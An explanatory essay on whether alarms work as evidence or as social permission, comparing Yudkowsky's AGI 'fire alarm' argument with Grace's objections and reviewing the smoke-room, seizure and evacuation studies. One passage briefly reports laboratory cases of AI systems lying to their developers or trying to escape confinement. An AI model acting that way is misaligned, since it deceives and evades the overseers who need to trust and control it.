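# Do Alarms Give Evidence or Permission? Objections to the Permission View

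## The claim that alarms grant permission, and what its critics dispute

An alarm is a signal that people set up in advance to warn of a danger, such as a siren that sounds when a detector picks up smoke. On the ordinary account, the evidence view, people leave when they hear the siren because it makes them think a fire is more likely. On the permission view, the siren works mainly by making it socially safe to leave. People in a smoky room may already suspect a fire but stay in their seats because nobody wants to be the one who panicked over burnt toast. After the siren, nobody will laugh at them for walking out.

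The permission view spread through "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in October 2017. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI from harming people. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that can match people at all kinds of intellectual work. He argued against the opinion that work on the dangers of AGI could wait for a clearer sign that AGI was close. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the essay by quoting its closing choice: "You can either act despite that, or not act." The AI forecaster Katja Grace (2021) gave the fullest reply four years later in *Beyond fire alarms*. She agreed with about half of what he wrote but rejected his account of alarms.

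### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, students reported the smoke 75% of the time when alone, but less than 40% of the time when three sat together. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to people not wanting to look frightened of something that may be harmless, so each student tries to appear calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which each member of a group privately doubts the apparent consensus but takes the others' calm for their real opinion. It also happens after a bad lecture, when the lecturer asks for questions, nobody raises a hand, and each student concludes that only he failed to follow.

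The argument's next claim, about self-knowledge, is its most contestable. The students in the smoke feel unsure, and they take this for uncertainty about the fire. Yudkowsky thinks they misread the feeling. In his view, they waver because they worry that other people believe differently, and they stay in their chairs because they are reluctant to look foolish.

Yudkowsky bases this claim on a comparison between smoke and fire alarms. A signal is evidence of danger if it is more probable when there is danger than when there is none. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the signal is, measures the strength of the evidence. By this measure, he argues, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. He could not recall ever leaving a building for an alarm when there was a fire. If people stayed put around smoke because they doubted there was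 a fire, they should hesitate even more at an alarm, yet they leave. He concludes that, besides providing evidence, the alarm creates common knowledge that leaving is now acceptable.

"Common knowledge" has a technical meaning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates with a class whose instructor will be late. If every student has heard this privately, the class has shared knowledge, which the encyclopedia calls mutual knowledge. Everyone knows, but each student may think she is the only one. Once somebody says aloud that the instructor will be late, everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. On Yudkowsky's account, people in a smoky room have at best shared knowledge that something may be wrong, and the siren gives them common knowledge that anyone may leave.

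Strict common knowledge is hard to achieve, because it fails if even one student might have been dozing during the announcement. Theorists have therefore developed weaker notions, in which everyone thinks it likely enough that everyone else thinks the announced fact likely. The permission view needs only a weaker notion of this kind, since a person just has to be fairly confident that the others will not take her for a fool.

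Yudkowsky extends the argument from fires to AGI by claiming that every sign of approaching AGI will be open to dispute. When a machine does something that people thought only a general intelligence could do, observers learn partly that machines have improved and partly that the task was easier than it looked. He thinks that when the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned mostly about chess. Outsiders can't rely on expert opinion either, because progress depends on the few people who know the most, and even they misjudge it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky adds that some prominent AI researchers had already published what would convince them that AGI was near, such as seeing for themselves how to build it with the tools they had, which would come too late to serve as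 a warning. He concludes that no sign short of a working AGI will be accepted by everyone and known by everyone to be accepted.

He thought that he had already seen some smoke in AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016 with methods that struck him as fairly general, and he changed his own estimates because of it. He claimed only that people would probably remain unable to tell whether AGI was near, not that it was. He allowed that, shortly before the end, the signs might become blatant enough for people to say without embarrassment that AGI was ten or fifteen years off, though he expected others to keep disputing it. He also granted that a siren is some evidence of fire. His dispute with the evidence view is therefore about whether alarms move people mainly by giving them evidence or by giving them permission, which is harder to settle than whether either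 effect exists.

A "fire alarm" in this sense also differs from a "warning shot", though writers on AI often conflate the two. AI Impacts, the research project that published Grace's essay, cites a definition of a warning shot as a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk indirectly, by making people more worried about later catastrophes. A warning shot therefore requires large-scale harm, while a fire alarm requires only common knowledge that action is due and acceptable. A disaster might be a warning shot and still leave people arguing about whether to act.

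Yudkowsky has since hardened his position. In 2025 he and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, under the heading *Will there be warning shots?*, they count as warning signs the AI systems that lied to their developers or tried to escape confinement in laboratory tests, and they describe the public's response as a collective shrug. That response fits the permission view and the evidence view about equally well. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that the escape attempts happened in a small fraction of runs and in contrived set-ups, and that the systems may have been only playing a role. A reader who shrugged for those reasons was weighing the evidence, rightly or wrongly, and may have felt no embarrassment.

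### What Grace disputes

Grace calls the social half of Yudkowsky's account "fear shame", the hypothesis that people act less cautiously when others can see them because they expect to be judged for looking afraid. She tentatively accepts this hypothesis, but she denies that alarms work mainly by lifting the shame. She also denies that people facing a danger cannot act until something lifts it.

She guesses that fire alarms mostly help by alerting people who have little or no evidence of a fire because they are asleep or in another part of the building. When she looked for stories of people saved by an alarm, she found some about people who woke in the night, but none about a group that had been too embarrassed to leave until a siren sounded. She admits that the second kind makes a poorer story, and a quick search is weak evidence anyway. But her point weakens Yudkowsky's comparison between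 smoke and sirens, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that the odds of a fire in a building are 1 to 1,000, that smoke under a door has a likelihood ratio of 200, and that a siren has a ratio of 20. Smoke alone raises the probability of fire to about 17%, and the siren alone raises it to only about 2%. But for a sleeper who has seen no smoke, the siren makes a fire about twenty times as likely. Somebody already sitting in the smoke has both signals once the siren starts. If the two were independent, the probability would reach 80%. They are not, because burnt toast can cause both, but the siren still adds some evidence.

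This does not refute all of Yudkowsky's case. The students in the experiment were awake and could see the smoke, so unawareness of it, which keeps a sleeper in bed, cannot explain why they stayed. Whether people facing AGI are more like the sleeper or the students depends on which people one has in mind. AI researchers have all seen much the same evidence, but a voter who has never thought about AGI may learn a great deal from one clear signal.

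Grace also doubts that hesitation is always a failure. If three people are each unsure whether the smoke is alarming, their impressions together may justify staying put. A lone student has only one doubtful impression and good reason to go and look. We therefore can't tell from the difference between groups and individuals which of them is making the mistake. Researchers also don't put their subjects in real danger, so whether groups underreact depends on how thoroughly the experimenters misled them. Those who failed to report the smoke said afterwards that they had not thought it was a fire. Grace gives this little weight, since a person who wants to avoid looking scared may well talk himself into believing the smoke is steam. But their reports do mean that some of the hesitation could be rational doubt, the reasonable judgement that a danger is unlikely or that action would be premature.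 Embarrassment might even help by restraining people who would otherwise take burdensome precautions too quickly.

Grace also questions whether fear is what people are hiding. It feels hard to wear a cape in public, or to leave a room full of people doing questionnaires when hundred-dollar bills seem to be falling past the window, though neither would make someone look frightened. She borrows a friend's word, "groupstruck", for people held back by the presence of observers, and suspects that the broader reluctance to stand out explains more than fear shame does. The permission view can easily accommodate this, because it needs only a social penalty for reacting, whether or not the penalty is for cowardice.

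Her remaining objection is that people often act without any moment of common knowledge. At about three one morning in 2017, her boyfriend put his head round her door to ask whether she could smell smoke. She could, but she had already checked the house, and people on Twitter could smell it too, so it was probably a large fire far away. He went back to bed. If company mainly caused paralysis, she remarks, it would be surprising that he sought her out at all. She thinks groups usually handle danger this way: somebody mentions a worry lightly, others respond with slightly more or less concern, someone goes to look, and the group gradually becomes more or less alarmed. In a large society, a few people call the problem early and bear the embarrassment, which makes it easier for others to follow. She sets this gradual-escalation view beside Yudkowsky's model, with the caution that she may have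 misread him.

| | Yudkowsky's model, as Grace reads it | Grace's model |
|---|---|---|
| Why people hold back | They expect others to judge their fear, and mistake this for doubt about the danger | People act less, on average, when others observe them, so concern builds slowly, but it does build |
| The time before AGI | The "uncertainty" continues fairly evenly to the end | The evidence and the way society digests it keep changing |
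| What an alarm would do | Lift the curse, but there is none for AGI | Speed things up, as other implausible events would too |
| The choice | Act in the present uncertainty or wait until it is too late | Choose the point in a gradual escalation at which to act |
| The advice | Act, because the inaction comes from social psychology and not from judgement | Correct one's own view for the bias, and look for ways to weaken it in public discussion |

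One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Beyond fire alarms* argued that Yudkowsky could happily agree that alarms are rare in nature. Common knowledge takes effort to create, the commenter reasoned, so we should expect it to be missing where nobody has made that effort, and its absence may be why societies handle risks badly. The commenter also asked how COVID-19 became as bad as it did, or how the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters happened, if gradual escalation works. These examples are a fair challenge to any suggestion that gradual escalation is good enough. They do not show that a lack of common knowledge was the cause, because a shortage of evidence or a conflict of interest could also produce a late response.

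Grace writes that gradual escalation "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge", and in a footnote she says that she is more worried about AI than average and suspects that the agreed moment to act will come too late. She and Yudkowsky agree more about the state of the world than one would expect from their models, but they differ over what a person should infer from the absence of an alarm. Yudkowsky takes it as a reason to stop waiting and act on the evidence already available. Grace replies with the case of a society that believes the earth is flat and frowns on dissent. A member who hears that no decisive round-earth event will ever come has learned nothing about the shape of the earth. That person should ask how much their neighbours influence their opinion, correct for that, and then go by the evidence.

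### When a person reacts

The disagreement becomes easier to handle with a simple rule for when somebody reacts to a possible danger. She reacts when

p × L > c + s × (1 − q)

where p is the probability of danger as she sees it, L is the loss that she avoids by reacting, c is the cost of reacting, s is the social penalty she expects from people who think the reaction unwarranted, and q is the share of onlookers who she thinks would approve. An alarm that works as evidence raises p. An alarm that works as permission raises q.

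Suppose L is 1,000, c is 5 and s is 40, all in the same unit. A woman in a smoky meeting room thinks there is a 2% chance of a dangerous fire and expects a quarter of her colleagues to approve if she leaves. The left side is 20 and the right side is 35, so she stays. If a siren then raises only the share she expects to approve, to three quarters, the right side falls to 15 and she leaves. If the siren instead leaves q unchanged and raises her probability of fire to 4%, the left side rises to 40 and she also leaves. An observer who sees only that she left can't tell which of the two the siren changed.

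The rule also separates two kinds of hesitation. If p × L is smaller than c, the person would stay even if everyone approved of her leaving, and her doubt is rational as long as p is reasonable. If p × L lies between c and c + s × (1 − q), only the others' opinion is holding her back. Yudkowsky believes that a great many people who say they are uncertain about AGI are in the second position, and he offers a thought experiment to help people tell which position they are in. Grace raises the possibility that a group that stays put is in the first position and is right to stay, but she too advises people to take seriously the likelihood that they are biased towards incaution or inaction.

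How much permission can matter depends on the size of L. If s stays at 40 and L is a million, a rise in p of 0.004 percentage points moves a person as far as a change from unanimous disapproval to unanimous approval. So when a life is at stake, embarrassment should keep someone in her chair only if she thinks the danger is very improbable, or if she is not weighing embarrassment against the danger. But L is only the loss that reacting now would avoid, which can be much less than the whole loss. A student who waits another minute to see whether the smoke thickens still has most of her chance of escape. A single researcher who speaks up about AGI may lower the risk by a minute amount while bearing the whole social penalty herself. Permission can therefore matter most where delay seems to do little harm, or where one person's reaction achieves little unless others join in.

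An alarm can also work through c. A siren loud enough to hurt makes staying unpleasant, and a rule that everyone must leave makes staying a violation. Grace thinks both effects help alarms clear buildings. In such cases, people may leave without thinking the danger is any greater or feeling any more sympathy for cautious people.

The main problem is that p and q do not change independently. Whether onlookers approve of a person leaving depends on how likely they think a fire is, so a signal that gives them evidence of a fire also gives her permission to leave. Their behaviour is also evidence for her. Grace points out that when one person walks out, those who remain think a fire more likely and realise that everyone else does too, which makes it less embarrassing to follow. Likewise, a student who takes his neighbours' blank faces for their real opinion lowers his estimate of p, on bad evidence,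 as well as his estimate of q. Yudkowsky's own account relies on pluralistic ignorance, which therefore works partly by changing beliefs about the fire.

Even an announcement of something everyone already knows can give people new evidence by making it common knowledge, as a puzzle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Several people have eaten barbecued ribs, and two of them have sauce on their faces. Each can see every face but her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, which everyone can already see, and says that he will ring a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. At the first ring nobody moves. Each messy diner now reasons that if her own face were clean, the other messy diner would have seen no sauce on anyone else and wiped her face at the first ring. Since the other diner did not, her own face must be messy too. At the second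 ring both wipe their faces.

Real cases show the same mixture. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander defended a 2026 open letter that raised the option of slowing down AI development. He argued that one of its merits was making it common knowledge inside the AI companies that their executives approve of favouring a slowdown. That is a claim about q, and a clear statement of the permission view. But an engineer who learns that her executives would accept a slowdown may also infer that they have seen something worrying, which would change her estimate of p too.

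A test that separates evidence from permission must change one while holding the other fixed. Comparing people alone with people in groups does not do this, because a person alone escapes both the others' judgement and the misleading evidence of their calm. A better test gives two groups the same information about a danger and tells only one of them that everyone has received it. If that group acts more, the content of the warning cannot be the reason. The reverse test uses a private warning that no onlooker knows about, which can raise a person's estimate of the danger without making anyone else more likely to approve of their acting.

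## The smoke-filled room experiment

The 1968 experiment on which Yudkowsky bases his account of alarms did not include an alarm. It bears on his argument about hesitation. People in a group may ignore smoke because they fear embarrassment, in which case a signal that removes the embarrassment should free them to act. Or their companions' calm may have persuaded them that the smoke is harmless, in which case they lack evidence of danger.

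Latané and Darley wanted to know why witnesses to emergencies so often do nothing. The question had become famous after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, which the *New York Times* described as an attack that 38 people watched without calling the police. Later work by Manning and colleagues, cited in Barleben and O'Mahony's teaching chapter *Bystander Effect*, left it unclear whether any neighbour heard her cries and failed to act. The experiments do not depend on the story, because the psychologists staged their own emergencies and varied who was present.

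### What happened in the room

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) invited students to talk about life at an urban university and gave them a questionnaire to fill in while they waited. The experimenters then blew white artificial smoke into the waiting room through a small vent in the wall. They watched in secret until somebody left to report it or six minutes had passed, when the smoke was thick enough to obscure vision.

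Some students waited alone. Others waited with two actors, who glanced at the smoke and went back to their questionnaires. The rest waited in groups of three real subjects.

| Who was in the room | Real subjects | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One subject alone | 24 | 18 people (75%) |
| One subject and two passive actors | 10 | 1 person (10%) |
| Three real subjects | 24, in 8 groups | 3 people, each in a different group (38% of groups) |

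The 38% is the share of groups, not people, that reported the smoke, and a group of three has three chances to produce a reporter. Lone subjects failed to report it 25% of the time. If each group member had behaved like a lone subject, regardless of the other two, nobody would have reported it in 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 1.6%, of groups, so about 98% should have had a reporter. The small samples don't account for the gap. By the usual 95% standard, the true reporting rate for lone subjects could have been as low as 53%, which would still put a reporter in about 90% of groups. By the same standard, three groups out of eight are hard to reconcile with a true group rate above about 76%.

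Three of the 24 people in the real groups went for help, compared with one of the ten who sat with actors. So strangers with no instructions held one another back about as much as actors pretending not to care.

Subjects in groups were also slower to respond. The typical lone subject reported the smoke within two minutes of noticing it, while only one of the 24 people in groups reported it in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant. The median lone subject noticed the smoke in under five seconds, but the median time before anyone in a group noticed it was 20 seconds. Latané and Darley attribute this to manners, since a person alone looks around freely and a person among strangers avoids seeming to stare. Grace wonders whether the cause is more basic, and people who sense a consensus that all is well avoid looking for signs against it. Whatever the reason, a delay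 of about 15 seconds cannot explain why most groups did nothing for six minutes.

### What the silent subjects said

In interviews afterwards, subjects were unsure what the smoke was, whether or not they had reported it. Those who had not reported it all said they had rejected the idea of a fire. Many had decided it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Several thought the experimenters had let in smog to imitate a city. Two people, in different groups, believed it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly, and this did not disturb them. Some supposed it must be part of an experiment and stayed where they were.

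Latané and Darley took these answers largely at face value. On their account, a person who sees something ambiguous looks to others to find out what it means, and if they seem relaxed he concludes that it is harmless. They considered the alternative that company makes people better able to face danger, but rejected it because company had changed how subjects interpreted the smoke, not how much danger they said they could stand. Under the rule that a person reacts when p × L > c + s × (1 − q), they think the companions lowered p, the subject's own estimate of the danger. Hidden fear would work through s, the expected penalty for reacting, and q, the share of onlookers who would approve.

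Yudkowsky's essay on the permission view treats the experiment as having more or less established pluralistic ignorance. Pluralistic ignorance requires both a reason why each person looks calm and an effect of that calm on everyone else. The experiment is strong evidence for the effect but much weaker evidence about the reason. In the condition with actors, the companions looked calm because the experimenters had told them to, so the 10% figure doesn't show why real people put on a calm face. Only the eight groups of real subjects provide evidence about that, and their members did not say that they had been hiding any fear.

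The subjects' answers do not settle much, though. Almost all of them also claimed to have paid little or no attention to the other people in the room, even though the presence of those people had greatly affected what they did. They were either unaware of the influence or unwilling to admit it. This gives Yudkowsky some support, because his theory requires people to be wrong about what is holding them back. But someone who had unknowingly taken his cue from two calm faces, and who felt no embarrassment, would give the same answers. Grace is also less sure than Latané and Darley that one can separate interpretation from bravado, since an inclination to be fearless might itself lead a person to see steam where he would otherwise have seen smoke.

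### What two calm companions are worth as evidence

On the rational-doubt reading of the experiment, nobody was embarrassed and nobody made a mistake. People in groups normally share information and partly defer to one another, so Grace finds it neither surprising nor worrying that one real subject beside two calm actors stays in his chair. She compares him with someone surrounded by actors who claim to have thought about AGI and found it to be totally fine. That person would probably not make AGI a priority either, and she sees nothing wrong with that.

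An illustrative calculation shows how strong the effect of deference could be. Suppose a subject thinks danger and no danger equally likely. Suppose also that anyone who sees the smoke will act with probability 0.75 if there is danger, and with probability 0.40 if there is none, since some people go and check on harmless steam. A companion who does nothing is then an event of probability 0.25 if there is danger and 0.60 if there is not. If the two companions judge independently, the probability that both do nothing is 0.0625 given danger and 0.36 given none. The subject's probability of danger should fall from 50% to

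0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.36) ≈ 15%.

Fifteen percent is still far too high a chance of fire for anybody to sit through, so this does not yet justify the groups' staying. But students in a university building presumably start from much lower odds. The woman in the smoky meeting room, from the earlier example, put the chance of a dangerous fire at 2%, and would lose 1,000 by ignoring one and 5 by leaving. Alone, she leaves, because her expected loss from staying is 20. On the same assumptions about how people act, two calm companions lower her estimate to about 0.35%. Her expected loss from staying is then 3.5, so she stays. She would do so even if both companions had promised not to laugh at her for leaving, so rational doubt can produce the difference between the lone subjects and the groups without any social penalty.

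The weak point is the assumption that each companion has made up his mind independently. If the others are also waiting to see what everyone else does, their inaction gives almost no information about the smoke. According to *Group influences on the helpfulness of accident witnesses*, a witness to a crisis wants confirmation that he has read it correctly, and people facing something new and ambiguous are likely to hold back their words and facial expressions until they get it. Their silence and composure then make it look as if they have decided that nothing is wrong.

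The smoke experiment suggests that such composure is weak evidence of safety. Of the 24 subjects in groups of three, 18 had two companions who never reported the smoke: the 15 people in groups where nobody reported it, and the three people who reported it themselves. If a real fire would have produced the same smoke and the same behaviour, a person in danger would see two inactive companions 75% of the time. Even if companions were certain to stay put when there was no danger, the likelihood ratio of their inaction could not be lower than 0.75. At that ratio, a subject who starts with a 50% probability of danger should lower it to 43%, not to 15%. The woman in the meeting room goes from 2% to about 1.5%, compares 15 with 5 and ought to leave. If she expects a social penalty of 40 and the approval of only a quarter of the room, she compares 15 with 35 and stays.

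A careful reasoner who knew how people behave in groups should therefore give almost no weight to the others' calm. Most of the students presumably did not know this. Someone who assumes that the people beside him have looked at the smoke and judged it, when they are only waiting, makes an honest mistake about evidence, and he can make it without fearing embarrassment. The rational-doubt reading may describe his state of mind correctly and still fail to justify what he does.

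### Whether the group errs or the individual

Everything so far assumes that the lone subjects got it right, but Grace points out that the experiment does not establish this. People may judge risks poorly on their own and tend to check many things that don't need checking, and company may restrain them through reassurance, conformity and shame. She would not be very surprised if humans were better suited to handling danger in groups. She also thinks the groups deserve some benefit of the doubt because they were correct that there was no fire.

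She offers some weak evidence from outside the laboratory. People often warn against starting a panic, which would be an odd worry if groups always underreacted. She asked her Twitter followers whether they more often feared judgement for taking a precaution or for not taking one, and a sizeable minority said for not taking one. She also guesses that society does more about climate change and the risks of AI than people would if each were isolated from everyone else on these subjects. According to Barleben and O'Mahony, the psychologist Cherry makes a related objection, that research on bystanders treats holding back as a failure of personal responsibility when people may have legitimate reasons for it, such as fear for their own safety, distrust of the police or earlier trauma.

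In the smoke-filled room, the case against the groups is the stronger one. They were right that there was no fire only because the experimenters had made sure of it, so their being right does not show that staying put made sense given what they could see. A lone subject who reported the smoke just walked out and told somebody, which took almost no effort and is how an unsure person would find out more. The groups did not do that, even as the room filled with smoke.

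Grace suggests that three doubtful impressions together may justify staying put, but this also requires the three people to exchange their impressions. In her own examples, somebody asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, and somebody else answers. People who only look at each other's blank faces haven't exchanged impressions. Her defence of groups works better for groups that talk, and she seems to accept this, since one of her proposals is to have people discuss a worry in pairs before they face a large room. She guesses that subjects in the smoke experiment would have left sooner if the questionnaire had involved sending messages to a partner.

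Three quarters of the subjects who were alone reported the smoke, though they had as much reason as the subjects in groups to trust the laboratory. So even if that trust was reasonable, because universities usually keep their volunteers safe, it doesn't explain why subjects in groups reported the smoke less often.

### Bystanders who could not see one another

In the smoke-filled room, each person could see the others and be seen by them, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. In the same year, Darley and Latané (1968) published *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, an experiment in which subjects could neither see the others nor be seen by them. Each student sat in a separate room with headphones and a microphone, supposedly to discuss personal problems anonymously over an intercom. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the other voices were recordings. One of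 them mentioned early on, with obvious embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and went quiet. The experimenters timed how long the subject took to leave the room and tell someone.

Darley and Latané varied how many other people the subject believed were listening. If bystanders act independently, the chance that at least one of them responds is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is the individual rate and n the number of bystanders. The last column of the table applies this formula, which appears in their paper, to their figures for the end of the seizure.

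| Other listeners, as the subject believed | Subjects | Responded before the seizure ended | Average time to respond | Chance of at least one response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | about 85% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | about 84% |

Subjects in the seizure experiment could not see the other listeners or be seen by them. All those who thought they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, but only 62% of those who thought four others were listening did. Changed interpretation cannot explain this, because subjects got no sign of how the others interpreted the seizure. Fear of the other listeners' judgement does not easily explain it either, as Grace admits in a note on her essay.

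Darley and Latané's explanation is diffusion of responsibility. A lone witness knows that only he can get help. With four others listening, he shares the duty and the blame, and somebody else may already have gone for help. In the rule, this last possibility reduces L, the loss that a person avoids by reacting. If the chance that someone else will act in time is h, his own action saves only L × (1 − h). If four listeners each respond 31% of the time, h is about 77%, so a fifth listener who knew these rates would expect his own effort to add less than a quarter of what it would add if he were alone. He might be selfish to stay put, but he could do so without misjudging the emergency or fearing ridicule.

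When the experimenter came in, the subjects who had done nothing often asked whether the victim was all right, and many had trembling hands and sweating palms. Darley and Latané concluded that these subjects were still undecided when the six minutes ran out, rather than having decided not to help. They describe a conflict between guilt at leaving a person in distress and several worries about acting, including the worry of making fools of themselves by overreacting. Even a lone listener would have faced this embarrassment in front of the experimenters. The presence of others reduced the pressure to help, so the embarrassment had more influence on the decision. The seizure experiment therefore shows that a group can hold people back without embarrassing them any further, though embarrassment still plays a part.

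When asked afterwards to tick the thoughts that had crossed their minds, the subjects ticked few, and the groups did not differ significantly in which thoughts they ticked. The most common were that they didn't know exactly what was happening (26 of 65 people), that it might be fake (20), and that they didn't know what to do (18). As in the smoke experiment, people insisted that the presence of others had made no difference to them.

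Yudkowsky's AGI essay leaves out diffusion of responsibility, though his earlier post *Bystander Apathy*, on the forum LessWrong, lists it as one of the two main causes in the standard account. The omission matters if the lesson is applied to large risks, where almost everybody can believe that someone better placed is already working on the problem. An alarm that only makes it acceptable to worry would not change that belief.

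In the smoke room, diffusion of responsibility probably mattered less. Each subject could see that his companions had not left, so he had no reason to think somebody had already raised the alarm. The danger threatened him too. He could still feel that reporting the smoke was no more his job than theirs.

### Who sees and who is seen

Grace says it pains her to need two theories for two such similar results, but a later experiment by Latané and Darley suggests that both are needed. They linked bystanders by closed-circuit television so that they could control separately whether a subject could see the other bystander and whether the other could see him. EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology*, a reference article, names the three processes that the researchers thought were at work: audience inhibition (the fear of looking foolish to others), social influence (the use of others'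 behaviour as a guide to what is happening) and diffusion of responsibility. The television links switch the first two on and off.

| The subject can see the other bystander | The other bystander can see the subject | Processes that can hold the subject back |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Yes | No | Diffusion and social influence |
| No | Yes | Diffusion and audience inhibition |
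| Yes | Yes | All three |

This experiment comes close to the test needed to decide between the evidence and permission views. A subject who can see the other person but can't be seen may lower his estimate of the danger, but he has no reason to fear what the other person thinks of him. A subject who is visible but can't see the other person has an audience and learns nothing from it. People helped most when they were alone and less when they merely knew that another bystander was there. Seeing the other bystander or being seen by him reduced helping further, and subjects who could both see and be seen helped least.

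Both explanations of the smoke-filled room seem to be partly right. Other people's calm changes what people believe, and being watched makes them reluctant to act on those beliefs. The experiment does not support Yudkowsky's stronger claim that people who feel unsure about the danger are mostly misreading their worry about other people, because subjects with no audience still held back when they saw someone do nothing. It also counts against any explanation that leaves out embarrassment. It is only a rough guide to which effect is larger, since the size of each depends on how calm the other person looks and how much their opinion matters. The bystanders were also strangers watching a third person in trouble, and had less to lose than students in a burning building would have.

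### The wider record on bystanders

Later researchers have repeated the general finding many times. In 1981 Latané and Nida reviewed 56 comparisons between people alone and people in groups, covering some 6,000 subjects. Barleben and O'Mahony report that people alone helped more in 48 of these comparisons, and that overall about 75% of people alone helped, compared with less than 53% of people in groups.

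These rates are for individuals, but the smoke experiment is known for a result about whole groups. Yudkowsky's post on bystander apathy makes a general claim about groups too, that larger ones are less likely to act collectively as well as individually. The seizure figures support the collective claim for the first minute. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds a single bystander would have helped about half the time, while the chance of help from five was zero. By the end of the seizure, though, a victim with five listeners would have been about as likely to get help as a victim with one.

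Stalder's *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers* reexamined Latané and Nida's review with this distinction in mind and corrected a small miscalculation. When bystanders could communicate only in restricted ways, as in the seizure experiment, victims were significantly more likely to get help from a group than from an individual, and their chances rose with group size. When bystanders had full communication, as in the smoke room, group size did not change the likelihood of help on average. The contrast supports the idea that groups do worst when their members can watch one another. But the smoke result, in which groups of three did about half as well as single people, is an extreme case even among experiments with full communication.

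The most thorough review since then is a 2011 meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues of more than 7,700 subjects. Overall, people helped moderately less when others were present. The reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies, when the attacker was still present, and when helping carried a physical risk. Their explanation is that people recognise dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly, and that companions can help physically. The reduction was also smaller when the other bystanders were real subjects instead of passive actors, and when they were not strangers.

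On either view, the rule predicts a weaker effect in dangerous emergencies. When the danger is plain, p is high, other people's calm is not very convincing, and the social penalty is small compared with the loss. The weaker effect still limits how far the smoke-room result generalises. Three strangers facing a puzzling white vapour are nearly the worst case for a group, and colleagues who could see flames would probably behave quite differently. Defenders of Yudkowsky can answer that the risk of AGI is more like the vapour than the flames, and on his view it is, since he expects every sign to remain open to dispute. The finding about strangers would be harder for him to answer, because the people whose opinions matter most in AI research often know one another well.

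Philpot and colleagues later studied surveillance footage of 219 real public conflicts in Lancaster, Amsterdam and Cape Town for *Would I Be Helped?* (2020). In about nine out of ten, at least one bystander helped, and usually several did. The more bystanders there were, the more likely it was that someone would step in. This need not contradict the smoke-room result, because the study measured the chance that anyone would act, which can rise with the size of a crowd even while each member becomes less willing. A street fight also leaves little doubt about what is happening, and onlookers can see each other react to it. The footage fits Grace's account of escalation, in which one person acts and others find it easier to follow, better than it fits the idea that bystanders are generally paralysed.

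Who the onlookers are also matters. Barleben and O'Mahony describe work from 2008 in which Levine and Crowther showed people footage of a man attacking a woman and varied who else was watching with them. Women said they would be more likely to intervene when surrounded by other women, and less likely when with men. Men were most willing when they were the only man among women. A further study found the same pattern in people's actual behaviour in a similar situation. An audience can evidently encourage action as well as discourage it. The permission view can easily explain this, because q, the share of onlookers who would approve, depends on who they are. But the findings make it harder to maintain, as a general rule, that the presence of others suppresses concern until an alarm releases it.

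There is much less evidence on the smoke set-up than on the bystander effect. Many of the studies in the reviews concern people who need help, not threats to the witnesses, so they are only indirect evidence about why someone might ignore a danger to his own life. The central result, that groups of real strangers fail to report smoke, comes from eight groups of students in one laboratory in the 1960s. The psychologist Dominic Abrams took part in a more recent rerun with real participants, which survives as a video but has no published write-up. Abrams told Grace that, as he recalls, they also tried the condition with three real participants, and that people were always slower when they were not alone. She treats this as little more than anecdote. The video shows a lone subject jumping up to investigate and subjects beside actors staying in the room even though an alarm is also ringing. It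 does not show a group of only real participants.

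## Fire alarms in buildings

Yudkowsky argues that people in a group sit still beside smoke, as they did in the 1968 experiment, but leave when a fire alarm sounds, even though he thinks an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. However, researchers who study evacuations have found that people often stay where they are when an alarm sounds.

### What people do when an alarm sounds

*Time Delay to Start Evacuating Upon Hearing a Fire Alarm* (Proulx 1994) describes drills in four apartment buildings of about 100 apartments each, where video cameras recorded when people started to leave. Residents had received a memo announcing a drill in the coming week, and under the printed procedures everyone was supposed to leave or move to a place of refuge. Some people started to leave 30 seconds after the alarm began, and others took more than 24 minutes. Most of those who heard it started to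 leave after about two and a half minutes.

She and the engineer Ken Richardson discuss such delays in Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Evacuation* (2002). In experiments in mid-rise residential buildings, people took between 2.5 and 5.3 minutes to start leaving. They said they had been getting dressed, gathering valuables, finding children and pets, and looking into the corridor or out of the window to see what was happening. None of these reasons involves waiting for other people's approval, though few people would give that as a reason. The delays could be dangerous, because people may have less than two minutes to get outside safely once a smoke alarm sounds, according to an official estimate passed on by OCFA, the fire authority of Orange County in California.

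Proulx and Richardson add that people in large buildings tend to ignore fire alarms altogether, mainly because so many are false. A columnist in NFPA Journal (2017), the magazine of the US National Fire Protection Association, gives an example from an airport. An employee told him that alarms went off so often that the porters who push disabled passengers through the terminal ignored them unless they heard by radio that the emergency was real.

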